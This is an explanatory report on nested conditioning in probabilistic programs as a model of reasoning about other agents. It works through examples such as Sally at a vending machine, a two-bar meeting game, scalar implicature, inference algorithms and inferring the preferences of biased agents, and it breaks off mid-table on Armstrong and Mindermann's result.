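# Stuhlmüller and Goodman's nested-conditioning model of reasoning about other agents

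## What does it mean to put one inference inside another?

Nested conditioning is a technique for modelling how one agent reasons about the reasoning of another. It treats both agents' reasoning as probabilistic inference, and the observer's inference contains the observed agent's inference as one of its parts. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman described the technique in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (*Cognitive Systems Research*, 2014). Their subject is theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict what others do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, someone who sees a neighbour leave the house with an umbrella uses theory of mind to conclude that the neighbour expects rain.

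Bayesian models of the mind treat reasoning as conditioning. One starts with a probability distribution over possible states of the world, keeps only the outcomes that fit what one has observed, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Chen and Chang (2019), in slides that share the article's title, *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, write that the article was meant to fill a gap in earlier work, where modellers applied conditioning to their models from outside and the models had no way to contain it. This is awkward for modelling a mind, because a mind does some conditioning of its own. The abstract of Stuhlmüller's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, states the remedy, which is that conditioning in a probabilistic program can be "represented in a model, not just applied to a model".

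### Conditioning as an ordinary function

A probabilistic program is a program that makes random choices. Its return value can vary from run to run, and the frequencies of the values over many runs define a probability distribution. Church, the language of the 2014 models, is a Lisp-like probabilistic language that Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues introduced in *Church* (2008). Its operation for conditioning, `query`, takes definitions that generate a possible world at random, an expression to evaluate, and a condition. It samples a world in which the condition holds and returns the expression's value in that world.

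*Conditioning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* by Goodman, Joshua Tenenbaum and others, includes an example with three fair coins that each come up 0 or 1. `query` samples the value of the first coin, given that the three add up to at least 2. Four of the eight equally likely outcomes meet this condition, and the first coin is 1 in three of them, so `query` returns 1 with probability 3/4.

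The simplest way for a program to draw from a conditional distribution is rejection sampling, which takes four lines in Church. The program draws a world and tests the condition. If the condition fails, it discards that world and draws again.

```
(define (keep-trying draw ok?)
  (let ((x (draw)))
    (if (ok? x) x
        (keep-trying draw ok?))))
```

The function calls itself until a draw passes the test. The values it returns follow the conditional distribution exactly, because in the long run each value turns up as often as it does among the draws that pass. The textbook defines `query` by this procedure, but implementers may compute the same distribution by a faster method. Faster methods are useful because rejection sampling needs 1/*p* draws on average to produce one sample, where *p* is the probability that the condition holds.

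Those four lines use only ordinary recursion and random choice. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum conclude in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* that because the language can already express `query`, a `query` inside another `query` is a well-defined probabilistic inference like any other. But the Church paper's proof that a query is well defined assumes that its program and test both halt with probability one and that the test has some chance of being true. For example, if no button on a machine ever yields a cookie, a simulated customer who conditions on getting a cookie will keep drawing samples forever.

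In 2008, the Church paper made `query` an ordinary procedure that programs can nest. In their 2014 article, Stuhlmüller and Goodman argued that nesting is a general form for theory of mind, gave examples ranging from a coordination game to tic-tac-toe, and added an algorithm for computing the answers. WebPPL, a later probabilistic language embedded in JavaScript, replaces `query` with an operator called `Infer`, which the newer edition of the textbook nests in the same way in its chapter *social cognition*.

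The terminology has changed since 2014. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) uses "nested inference" for drawing samples from another query's conditional distribution, which is what Stuhlmüller and Goodman's models do. It uses "nested conditioning" for a different construction, in which an estimate of one query's normalising constant (the total probability of the outcomes that meet its condition) weights the runs of another. This report uses "nested conditioning" in its 2014 sense.

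### Sally at the vending machine

The textbook's chapter on nesting, *Inference about inference*, uses the example of a customer, Sally, and a vending machine with two buttons. Button a gives a bagel with probability 0.9 and a cookie with probability 0.1. Button b is "broken" and gives either food with probability 0.5. Sally and an observer both know this. The observer sees her press b and tries to infer which food she wanted.

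The model needs an account of how Sally chooses. The chapter starts from a principle of rationality, that people tend to choose actions they expect to achieve their goals, and turns it into a query: Sally imagines pressing a button at random, supposes that she gets what she wants, and infers which button she must have pressed. The supposition is hypothetical, and she need not believe that she will succeed. The observer's query then draws a goal at random, runs Sally's query with that goal, and keeps the goal if Sally's button matches the one observed. In slightly simplified form:

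```
(define (choose wanted)
  (query
    (define button (uniform-draw '(a b)))
    button
    (equal? (press button) wanted)))

(define (infer-goal seen)
  (query
    (define wanted (uniform-draw '(bagel cookie)))
    wanted
    (equal? (choose wanted) seen)))
```

The call to `choose` in the last line is enough to place Sally's inference inside the observer's, as one more random step in the observer's model of the world.

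Sally's query is small enough to work out by hand. Each button starts with probability 0.5, which the query multiplies by the button's chance of producing the food she wants. Adding the two products gives the normalising constant, and dividing each product by it gives the probability that she presses that button.

| Sally wants | Presses a and succeeds | Presses b and succeeds | Normalising constant | Probability that she presses b |
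|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cookie | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83 |
| a bagel | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.36 |

An observer who starts with even odds on the two foods therefore gives "cookie" a probability of 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), which is 0.70. The observer leans towards "cookie" even though button b does not, because Sally had a much better button for getting a bagel and did not use it.

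Now suppose the observer leaves out Sally's reasoning and writes a single flat query that draws a goal, a button and a food, and keeps the runs in which the food matches the goal and the button is b. The cookie runs survive with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and so do the bagel runs. The probability that Sally wants a cookie is therefore 0.50, the same as before the observer saw which button she pressed.

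Both programs use the same machine, the same prior odds and the same requirement that Sally get what she wants, but they apply that requirement differently. In the flat query, it affects the goal as well as the button. Bagels are easier to get from this machine, so before the button is observed, Sally wanted a bagel in 70 per cent of successful runs. Observing button b then favours the cookie by 0.83 to 0.36, and the two effects cancel. The first effect is a mistake, because a machine that readily gives out bagels is no evidence that this customer wants one. The nested program avoids it by applying Sally's condition only within her own query. Whatever goal the observer's query draws, dividing by 0.30 or 0.70 makes the probabilities of her two buttons sum to one.

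Those two constants reflect what Sally could have done instead, because each is a sum over both buttons, including the one she didn't press. Since b is equally likely to give either food, everything else cancels, and the observer's odds of cookie to bagel are 0.70 to 0.30, the two constants in reverse order. If button a were as broken as b, the constants would be equal and the observer would learn nothing from the press. They are also equal in an earlier version of the chapter's machine, in which b gives a cookie nine times in ten and a gives a bagel nine times in ten. There the nested and flat queries both give 0.90, so a modeller who tried only that machine would not notice that the two programs differ. Chen and Chang point out that the outer query cannot weigh a hypothesis without the inner query's normalising constant, which may be hard to compute.

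The effect also occurs when the inner query doesn't represent a mind. The same chapter opens with a factory where a tester lets through only widgets above some threshold, and an observer who sees widgets of size 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 come out has to infer the threshold. Thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would all have let these three through. With the chapter's probabilities, an observer who only rules out the impossible thresholds assigns a probability of 0.57 to a threshold of 0.5. An observer who models the tester's filter as a nested query assigns it 0.91, because a lower threshold would probably have let through some smaller widgets too.

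The observer's reasoning about Sally is usually called inverse planning, which means inferring someone's goals or beliefs by running a model of their planning backwards from their actions. With one customer and two buttons, it doesn't require a new kind of model. A modeller could work out the 0.83 and the 0.36 on paper and enter them in a table in an ordinary Bayesian network, an older formalism in which a fixed graph links a fixed set of variables. Stuhlmüller and Goodman had noted in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) that every conditional distribution has an equivalent model without conditioning. But the table would hold for only one machine. In the program, Sally's behaviour follows from the machine and her goal, so changing either one updates her choices automatically. The thesis makes the stronger claim that this expressive power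 is necessary for reasoning about reasoning. That is easier to accept for agents who model each other in turn, because nobody can fill in one agent's table before the other's.

### Why Sally sometimes presses the wrong button

A Sally who wants a cookie still presses a one time in six, although b is five times as likely to give her one. The textbook acknowledges that this way of choosing is not optimal and identifies it as softmax choice, in which an agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility times a constant. The 2012 paper gives the general formula, where *s* is the state of the world and the expectation runs over the agent's beliefs about it:

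P(action) ∝ exp(α · E[U(action; *s*)])

Sally fits it if the utility of a button is the logarithm of its probability of success and α is 1. The exponential then undoes the logarithm, so each button gets a probability proportional to its chance of success, which is what her query computes from an even prior. For the cookie, the utilities are log 0.1 = −2.30 and log 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference of 1.61 corresponds to the ratio of five to one.

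The constant α sets how reliably the agent takes the better option. Doubling it squares the ratio to 25 to 1, so Sally presses b with probability 0.96. A modeller can get the same result without exponentials by having Sally condition on two independent presses of the same button both succeeding. If the prior over actions makes some less likely than others, its logarithm adds to the utility and works like a penalty for effort.

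Conditioning on success suits goals that Sally either reaches or fails to reach, while the general formula also covers graded preferences. The two can also give different results when she is unsure how the machine works. Suppose there is a third button that, for all she knows, either always gives a cookie or never does, with even odds. Under her query, its overall success rate is 0.5, so she treats it exactly like b. But the formula's expectation requires computing the log probability of success in each state and then averaging. The state in which the button never works contributes minus infinity, so she never presses it. The identity holds only if the utility is the logarithm of her overall chance of success. Stuhlmüller and Goodman remarked in 2012 that, because the formula has an expectation inside the exponential, translating it directly into a sampling-based language seems to need extra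 constructs that let a program handle a whole distribution as an object.

The softmax choice rule also assumes that Sally's errors are random. She errs more often when the options are close in value, but never because her plan is mistaken. Modeling people with systematic biases requires a different inner model.

### Learning about tastes and about machines

The inner query also lets an observer reason about other unknowns, such as Sally's tastes. Suppose she has a lasting preference between cookies and bagels, the observer initially considers every strength of that preference equally likely, and she presses b three times on the machine with two reliable buttons. The observer should then expect her to want a cookie next time with probability 0.78. If both buttons give a cookie nine times in ten, the probability stays at 0.50 after the same three presses, because she would have pressed b just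 as often whatever she preferred. *Inference about inference* credits Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) with showing in young infants that the strength of such an inference depends on the alternatives.

The chapter also considers an observer who doesn't know what either button on the machine does but assumes that Sally does. The program chooses the machine at random inside the observer's query but outside Sally's. If the observer learns that Sally wanted a cookie and pressed b, the expected chance that b gives a cookie rises from 0.50 to about 0.59, even though no food has come out. Seeing b deliver one cookie would raise it to 0.67, so learning what Sally wanted and chose raises the estimate about half as much as seeing the cookie come out.

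In another variant, Sally can press a single button any number of times, with longer sequences less likely from the start. If she wants a cookie and presses twice, the observer gets evidence that two presses give a cookie and that one press probably does not, since pressing once would have been less trouble. This inference depends as much on Sally's knowledge of the machine as on her rationality. If she knew no more than the observer about how it works, she would choose the same way whichever machine she faced, and the observer could learn nothing about the machine from her choice.

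## What happens when agents reason about each other, and can it be computed?

Sally chooses a button without wondering who is watching her, but when two people each try to predict the other, neither prediction can be made first. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such problems in the 1950s. As the blog post *Reasoning about Reasoning* recounts, he told students that they had to meet in New York on a given date, but gave them no time or place and did not let them talk to each other. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Stuhlmüller and Goodman's 2014 article turned the problem into a small game with two people and two bars.

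### The meeting game

Alice and Bob want to meet but cannot contact each other. Both slightly prefer the same bar, and without further thought each would go there with probability 0.55. Since the two are alike, one function can stand for both of them:

```
(define (choose-bar depth)
  (query
    (define bar (if (flip 0.55) 'favoured 'other))
    bar
    (or (= depth 0)
        (equal? bar (choose-bar (- depth 1))))))
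```

At depth 0, an agent follows the preference. At depth 1, Alice samples a bar from the same preference, simulates a depth-0 Bob, and keeps her bar only if the simulated Bob chooses it too. The recursion depth is the number of these "I think that you think" steps before an agent follows the preference without simulating anyone.

At depth 1, both draws land on the favoured bar with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and on the other bar with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Dividing the first by their sum gives 0.60. The preference alone gives odds of 11 to 9, and each further level multiplies the odds by 11/9, so at depth *n* they are (11/9)ⁿ⁺¹.

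| Depth | Probability of the favoured bar | Chance that two such people meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

After ten levels of reasoning, a slight preference for one bar becomes a near-certainty of going there, but the chance of meeting rises slowly at first. Alice and Bob always meet inside Alice's query because it discards every run in which they don't. In the real world they reason separately, and if both reason to depth 2, they meet only 54 per cent of the time. Each also underestimates how deeply the other reasons, since a depth-2 Alice imagines a Bob who stops at depth 1. If both followed the rule "go to the favoured bar", they would always meet.

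### Stopping the regress

Without the depth counter, the program never halts, because no simulated Alice or Bob ever gets as far as choosing a bar. Solving for the odds algebraically doesn't determine which bar they choose either. If Alice and Bob had the same odds, and each person's odds had to be 11/9 times the other's, the odds would have to equal 11/9 of themselves. Only zero and infinity satisfy that, so either both always go to one bar or both always go to the other. The modeller therefore has to add something that ends the chain of simulations.

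*Inference about inference* describes two ways to stop the simulation. One is a counter like the one above. The other is a coin flip at each step that determines whether the agent keeps simulating or falls back on the default, so the depth varies between runs. *Reasoning about Reasoning* uses a coin flip in its own version of the meeting game and analyses the game with POPACheck, a tool that computes exact probabilities for such programs. Alice always simulates Bob, but Bob simulates Alice only with probability 0.2. Alice then goes to the favoured place with probability 0.61, and the two meet with probability 0.51, barely more than if neither had simulated the other.

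Bob flips the coin inside his own query, so conditioning changes the odds of the flip as well as his choice of place, a problem that a depth counter avoids. Runs in which he simulates Alice often fail the test and are discarded, while all the runs in which he doesn't simulate her pass. With the program's numbers, he simulates her in about 11 per cent of the remaining runs rather than 20.

The depth of reasoning can also reverse a conclusion. In another of the textbook's examples, a teacher has one of two three-sided dice and can tell a learner which one only by showing a side. Die A lands on red, green and blue with probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and die B with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The teacher shows green. A learner who assumes that the teacher rolled the die gives B a probability of 0.60, but one who assumes that the teacher chose the side to be understood gives B only about 0.42,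 because a teacher with die B could have shown red, which A never produces. The chapter credits this model to Shafto, Goodman and Frank (2012), whose experiments found that people reason like the second learner when they think a helpful teacher chose the examples, but not otherwise.

### Islanders and board games

The blue-eyed islanders puzzle involves more people and a longer chain of reasoning. Nobody on the island may know or discuss their own eye colour, though everyone can see everyone else's. Anyone who works out their own colour must announce it at noon and leave. One day a foreigner tells the whole tribe that at least one of them has blue eyes. If exactly one does, that person sees no other blue eyes and leaves on the first day. If two do, each expects the other to leave on the first day. When nobody goes, both realise that their own eyes are blue and leave on the second. By the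 same argument, *m* blue-eyed islanders all leave on day *m*.

The classic solution assumes that the islanders are perfect logicians. Chen and Chang consider a foreigner who adds that at least one islander raises a hand by accident 10 per cent of the time, and they report that the program needs only one more line of code to handle this. In the version that Stuhlmüller and Goodman ran in 2012, the islanders' behaviour was also partly random. With four islanders, all blue-eyed, the model gave a high probability that everyone would decide to leave on the fourth day, as in the logical puzzle.

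The 2014 article gives general code for two approximately optimal players of turn-taking games such as tic-tac-toe. The code separates the rules of the game from the model of the player, so a modeller can give one player a different way of thinking, such as a habit of misleading the opponent, without rewriting the game. Chen and Chang add that the approach does not scale to Go.

### What a listener infers from "some"

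Conversation has the same structure, since a speaker chooses words with a listener in mind and the listener knows it. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) used this to explain why "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, even though the sentence is also true if they all are. Linguists call this kind of inference a scalar implicature.

The model stops the regress with a literal listener, who takes each sentence at its dictionary meaning. The speaker follows the softmax rule, and the utility of saying words *w* in state *s* is

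U(*w*; *s*) = ln P(*s* | *w*),

where P is the literal listener's probability for the state after hearing the words. The actual listener then inverts this speaker by Bayes' rule. Suppose there are three apples, the speaker has seen all of them, and the softmax constant α is 1. "Some" fits one, two or three red apples, so a literal listener gives each a probability of 1/3. If all three are red, "all" earns a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/3, and the speaker says "some" one time in four. If one or two are red, "all" is false and the speaker always says "some". A listener who started with even odds on the three states therefore lowers the probability of three red apples from 1/3 to 0.11.

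Suppose the speaker sees only two of the apples, both red. Saying "all" might be false, and a false sentence has a utility of minus infinity, so the speaker says "some" even if the third apple is also red. Hearing "some" is therefore no longer evidence against three red apples. The model thus predicts that a listener will draw the implicature when the speaker has seen all the apples, but not when the speaker has seen only some of them.

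In the first experiment, fifty people recruited online read short stories about sets of three objects. In one story, letters to Laura's company almost always contain checks, and three letters arrive. Laura phones to say how many she has looked at and that some of the letters contain checks. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks, before and after her statement, and then bet on whether she knew the exact number. Each participant saw one story in which the speaker had looked at one object, one with two, and one with all three.

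When the speaker had seen all the objects, participants bet much less on three than on two. When she had seen only one or two, they did not. The second experiment, also with fifty people, replaced "some" with number words. If the speaker has looked at two of the three letters and says that one has a check, the total could be one or two but not three. As predicted, participants bet more on one than on three, and no more on one than on two.

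With two fitted parameters, the model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.96, with a typical error of about $9. Some participants thought that Laura knew the total even though she had not opened every letter, and for this analysis Goodman and Stuhlmüller excluded everyone who did not bet at least $70 the expected way on her knowledge. In the "some" experiment, this left 32 of 50 responses for one opened letter and 29 for two. The exclusions do not explain the result, because when Goodman and Stuhlmüller restored those responses and used each person's own estimate of what Laura knew, the correlation was still 0.95 for the averages and 0.75 for the median participant.

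The experiments are good evidence that listeners take the speaker's knowledge into account, which a self-contained grammar module would not do without extra mechanisms. They are weaker evidence of how many levels of social reasoning listeners use. The model assumes one level, and Goodman and Stuhlmüller take its fit to participants' bets as a sign that limited recursion is realistic, but they did not fit deeper versions to the same bets.

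### Why sampling gets expensive

One level also takes little computation. In the meeting game, the amount of computation rises quickly with depth if a program runs each query by rejection sampling. About half the time, the simulated partner picks the other bar, and the agent has to start again with a new simulation, which has restarts of its own. One sample takes an average of about 4 random draws of a bar at depth 1, 10 at depth 2, nearly 2,000 at depth 10 and about 850,000 at depth 20.

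The usual alternative to rejection is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which steps through possible runs of a program, comparing the probability of each new run with that of the last. But the inner query's normalising constants, like Sally's 0.30 and 0.70, don't cancel in that comparison, so the program has to compute them or use a sampling method that avoids computing them. Stuhlmüller and Goodman found that the expected running time on their model of language grew exponentially with the depth of nesting, both for rejection and for Markov chain Monte Carlo on top of rejection.

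### Solving equations instead

Stuhlmüller and Goodman's 2012 algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves a repeated subproblem once and reuses the answer. Storing the result of each function call in a table doesn't work for `query`, because a rejection sampler that discards a draw calls itself again with the same arguments, so the program would need the table entry in order to compute it.

The algorithm handles circular dependencies between function calls by writing equations for probabilities it cannot yet compute. It runs the program along every possible branch, pausing at each random choice and function call. The first time it reaches a call, it adds a node to a graph, and if it reaches the same function with the same arguments again, it links back to that node. The finished graph, which Stuhlmüller and Goodman call a factored sum-product network, contains only sums and products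 of probabilities and references between nodes, so it amounts to a system of equations.

For the meeting game at depth 1, let *x* be the probability that the query returns the favoured bar. Both agents pick that bar with probability 0.3025. They pick different bars with probability 0.495, in which case the query starts over and its chance is *x* again:

*x* = 0.3025 + 0.495*x*

The solution is 0.3025 / 0.505, or 0.60, the same as before. The algebra gives the normalising constant, 0.505, so there is no need to estimate it. A computer can also solve the equation by fixed-point iteration, starting with a guess and feeding each result back in. Starting from 0, it gets 0.30, 0.45 and 0.53, and approaches 0.60.

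Before solving the equations, the algorithm groups those that depend on each other circularly and orders the groups so that each uses only numbers from earlier groups. In the meeting game, the answer for depth 1 goes into the equation for depth 2, and so on. Depth 10 takes ten small equations instead of 2,000 draws, and depth 20 takes twenty equations. Stuhlmüller and Goodman found that the time also grew linearly with depth on the language model. Two earlier systems with exact inference, IBAL and PRISM, could not handle such programs, because infinitely many runs lead to the same result.

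The algorithm saves more computation when the subproblems overlap more. On a given day, all the blue-eyed islanders reason identically, as do all the others, so the algorithm merges the computations within each group. It could merge much less if every islander had a different error rate. Even with merging, Stuhlmüller and Goodman claim exact answers only for small populations. The algorithm also requires discrete random choices, so the modeller must divide any continuous quantities into steps.

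### When sampled beliefs go wrong

Many models are too large for exact methods, and sampling them can be inaccurate as well as slow. Church programs return samples rather than probabilities. If one agent's reasoning depends on how probable another agent finds something, the program has to estimate that probability by counting samples, and the estimate will be slightly off.

Sampling error does the most harm when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose Alice acts on whether Bob gives an event a probability below one half, and he gives it exactly one half. The correct answer is no, but about half of all sampled estimates fall below one half, and Alice then reaches the wrong answer with full confidence. A larger sample makes the estimate more accurate but no less likely to fall below one half.

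Softmax choices have no sharp threshold, but errors can still build up. In a meeting game where neither bar is better, exact computation gives each bar a probability of 0.50 at any depth. A program that estimates this even preference from 2,500 draws could easily get 0.51 instead. If it uses that estimate at every level, the odds of 51 to 49 multiply just as the 11 to 9 did, and the probability reaches about 0.70 by depth 20. A second run could just as easily reach 0.70 for the other bar.

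The `choose-bar` program avoids this fault when it runs by rejection, because it simulates the partner afresh for every attempt and never stores an estimate of anyone's preference. Its samples are exact at any depth, though slow to produce. The fault appears when a program estimates a probability and then applies a nonlinear function to it. With a softmax constant of 2, for instance, Alice may need the square of Bob's probability of going to the favoured bar. If that probability is 0.55, its square is 0.3025, but the square of an estimate from ten samples averages about 0.327. Averaging over a million simulated Alices does not remove that gap if each takes only ten samples of Bob.

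Chen and Chang refer here to Tom Rainforth's *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018), which treats nested inference as a special case of nested estimation, where one estimate feeds into another. For such an estimate to converge on the right answer, the number of samples has to grow without limit at every level, and the function applied to the inner estimate should have no jumps near the true value. If that function is smooth, the number of inner samples should grow roughly as the square root of the number of outer ones. Ten thousand simulated Alices would then need about a hundred simulated Bobs each, or a million in all, and each extra level of reasoning multiplies the number of samples again. Exact samples of the inner query avoid this multiplication when the outer query only has to compare them with something, as `choose-bar` does.

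### Keeping choices apart from beliefs

A program can also compute its answer correctly while the description of its agents is wrong. *Reasoning about Reasoning* introduces Alice's first random draw as her prior assumption about where Bob will go, but a few lines later returns the same variable as her own choice. The output is right under only one of these descriptions. In the two-bar game, a depth-1 Alice chooses the favoured bar with probability 0.60. As a belief about Bob, that number would be too high because it would count his preference twice. The Bob she imagines goes to the favoured bar with probability 0.55.

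Newer software separates an agent's own choice from the choices it imagines others making. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) discusses memo, a programming language built only for models of people reasoning about people. According to *memo tutorial sidebar*, a `chooses` statement specifies the agent who acts, the options and the weight on each one, while a `thinks` block contains what that agent imagines others doing. A memo programmer would put Bob's choice inside Alice's `thinks` block and her own choice outside it. Chandra and colleagues argue that specialised languages give up generality in return for programs that are shorter, faster and free of certain mistakes. Their example is Stan, a statistics language that prevents users from forgetting that one quantity depends on another and so misapplying Bayes' rule.

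Chandra and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to prefer a small language. They point out that each model in this tradition describes a particular agent in a particular task, such as a player of tic-tac-toe, and includes facts about the task that have nothing to do with minds. They propose that the language itself is a better candidate for a theory of mind than any of these models, because its grammar determines which thoughts about other people a person can express. On that view, a three-year-old who cannot yet represent false beliefs has a language that lacks some of the constructs in an adult's language.

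## Can the method recover the preferences of people who make mistakes?

Sally makes only random mistakes, so an observer who watches her for long enough will still find out what she likes. Some human mistakes don't average out. The online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2016, agentmodels.org) gives the example of Fred, who smokes every day, has tried several times to quit and still wants to. He knows the health risks and what the cravings are like, so a false belief can hardly explain his smoking. An observer who allows only for random error will conclude that Fred prefers to smoke.

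The book keeps the structure of the Sally model but makes the inner inference a planner that chooses a sequence of actions and may have a particular bias. The outer inference estimates the person's utilities, beliefs and biases together from their actions.

### Planning as reasoning about a later self

What someone should do now depends on what they will do next, so a planner has to predict its own later choices. The book compares this to game theory, except that the other player is the agent's future self. In the code, two functions call each other: `act` chooses an action by its expected utility, and `expectedUtility` calls `act` to predict what the agent will do afterwards. With discounting included, and slightly simplified, they look like this in WebPPL:

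```
var act = function(state, delay) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions)
    factor(alpha * expectedUtility(state, action, delay))
    return action
  }})
}

var expectedUtility = function(state, action, delay) {
  var u = utility(state, action) / (1 + k * delay)
  return isFinal(state) ? u : u + expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var next = transition(state, action)
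    var nextAction = sample(act(next, delay + 1))
    return expectedUtility(next, nextAction, delay + 1)
  }}))
}
```

`factor` adds a number to the log-probability of a run, so it acts as a soft condition, and here it produces softmax choice. `Infer` returns a whole distribution, which `expectation` averages. `delay` is the number of steps ahead the agent is looking, and it is 0 whenever the agent really acts.

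The outer inference treats a person as a list of parameters, θ = (*U*, *b*₀, α, *k*, ν, *C*). These are the person's utilities, initial beliefs, softmax constant and discount rate, a switch for whether they foresee their own bias, and the number of steps ahead that a short-sighted planner looks. After the observer has seen the states *s*, the person's observations *o* and the actions *a*, the posterior is

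P(θ | *s*, *o*, *a*) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ᵢ P(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ, *U*, α, *k*, ν, *C*),

where *b*ᵢ is what the person believes at step *i*. Each factor in the product is the softmax probability that `act` gives to the action the person took.

The book's chapter on several agents draws most clearly on nested conditioning. It names the 2014 article as its basis and reuses the examples of the two bars and tic-tac-toe. The chapters on a single biased agent draw more on other work. Psychologists had already inferred goals by inverse planning, computer scientists had a similar method called inverse reinforcement learning, and economists had described the biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), the conference paper behind those chapters, cites all three traditions but not the 2014 article, though its program has the same form as in nested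 conditioning.

### A preference that reverses

The bias the book covers at greatest length is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person values a reward of *u* at *u*/(1 + *k* · delay). Suppose *k* is 1 and a woman is walking along a road with a doughnut shop three minutes away and a café three minutes beyond it. The doughnut shop is worth 10 to her and the café 18. At the start, the discounted values are 10/4 = 2.50 for the doughnut shop and 18/7 = 2.57 for the café, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, it is worth 10 and the café only 18/4 = 4.5, so she goes in.

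Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same fraction for every minute of delay, can't produce this reversal. The café is always three minutes farther away than the doughnut, so the ratio of their values stays the same along the whole road.

A naive agent doesn't foresee the switch, because she assumes her later self will weigh the two rewards as she does now. A sophisticated agent foresees it and takes another road that avoids the doughnut shop, if there is one of the same length. She would give up as much as 0.07 of reward at the start to commit herself to the café. If the other road takes a minute longer, the café is worth only 18/8 = 2.25, and she heads for the doughnut from the beginning. In the code, changing `act(next, delay + 1)` to `act(next, 0)` turns the naive agent into the sophisticated one.

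Now suppose an observer knows that one place is worth 18 to her and the other 10, but starts with even odds on which is which. The woman reserves a table at the café before leaving, when she could have ordered a doughnut instead, and then stops at the doughnut shop on the way. With a softmax constant of 1, the observer's probability that she values the café more is as follows:

| What the observer sees | Observer who assumes no bias or discounting | Observer who knows she is a naive discounter |
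|---|---|---|
| Only the stop for a doughnut | 0.0003 | 0.50 |
| The reservation, then the stop | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The first observer, seeing only the stop, is almost certain of the wrong answer. The second learns almost nothing from the stop, because a naive discounter would stop regardless of which place she valued more. That observer learns much more from her reservation, because she made it while both rewards were distant. For the first observer, the evidence from the two choices cancels out, and one of the choices has to be a mistake with odds of about 3,000 to one against it.

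The book runs a similar comparison on procrastination. Someone has about ten days to do a task with a utility of −1, and the reward arrives the day after the work and shrinks by 0.1 for each day of waiting. Take a reward of 4 and a *k* of 2, both values that the book's model considers. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, and working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so a naive agent puts it off. The agent does the same every day until the last, when the only alternative is never doing the task, and then works because that is still worth slightly more than nothing.

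With two days left, an observer who assumes no bias gives only a 0.005 probability that the person will do the work at the last minute, while one who allows for naive discounting gives about 0.2. When the person then does the work, the first observer has to conclude that they value the reward highly and act almost at random. The second observer raises the estimate of how much the person values the reward but hardly changes the estimate of how randomly they act.

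### Restaurants and human judges

Evans and colleagues tried the method on walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each restaurant has an immediate utility, for eating there, and a delayed one, for how the person feels afterwards. In the first scenario, a walker takes the shortest route to the café but turns into the doughnut branch beside it, although the other branch was closer to the start. The model infers either that the walker's choices are very noisy or that the walker is naive. A naive walker must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not so much more that they would have resisted the temptation.

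In the second scenario, a walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut branch, as a sophisticated agent would. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed, the walker may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The model keeps both explanations. The more probability it assigns to the walker having believed the shop was open, the higher its estimate of how much the walker values noodles.

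The third scenario shows the same person on three walks, two of which end at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, although counting choices would favour doughnuts, because temptation can explain the doughnuts and foresight can explain the detour.

An imaginary walker's true preferences can't be checked, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. In their first experiment, 120 people saw two episodes in which the walker went to the café, followed by one of the first two walks. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second, above alternatives such as a wish for variety.

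In the second experiment, people wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier episodes, 31 for the first walk and 40 for the second. Without that background, false beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than temptation, both in the model and among the judges. Evans and colleagues report that the three leading types of explanation were the same for the model and the judges. This is a lenient test because there were only four types, and the fourth was "other".

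In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 per cent said that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59 per cent, but the result is weak evidence that the model matches people's judgements. Their stated margin of 7 points includes an even split, and a 95 per cent margin would be nearly twice as wide if each person answered once. The result does count against the idea that people assume someone values most what they choose most often, since about half the participants went against the two-to-one count.

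The judges' answers are also only a proxy for the truth. If people share a mistaken theory of temptation, a model that matches their answers will contain the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities for further work.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even knowing what a person would do in every situation would not reveal what the person wants. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which contains all of the person's rationality and bias and turns the rewards into behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any behaviour there is a planner that ignores the rewards and always outputs that behaviour.

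The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given planner and reward function. By that measure, several absurd explanations do as well as the sensible one or better. For the woman who stops for a doughnut, they would be these:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
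|---|---|---|
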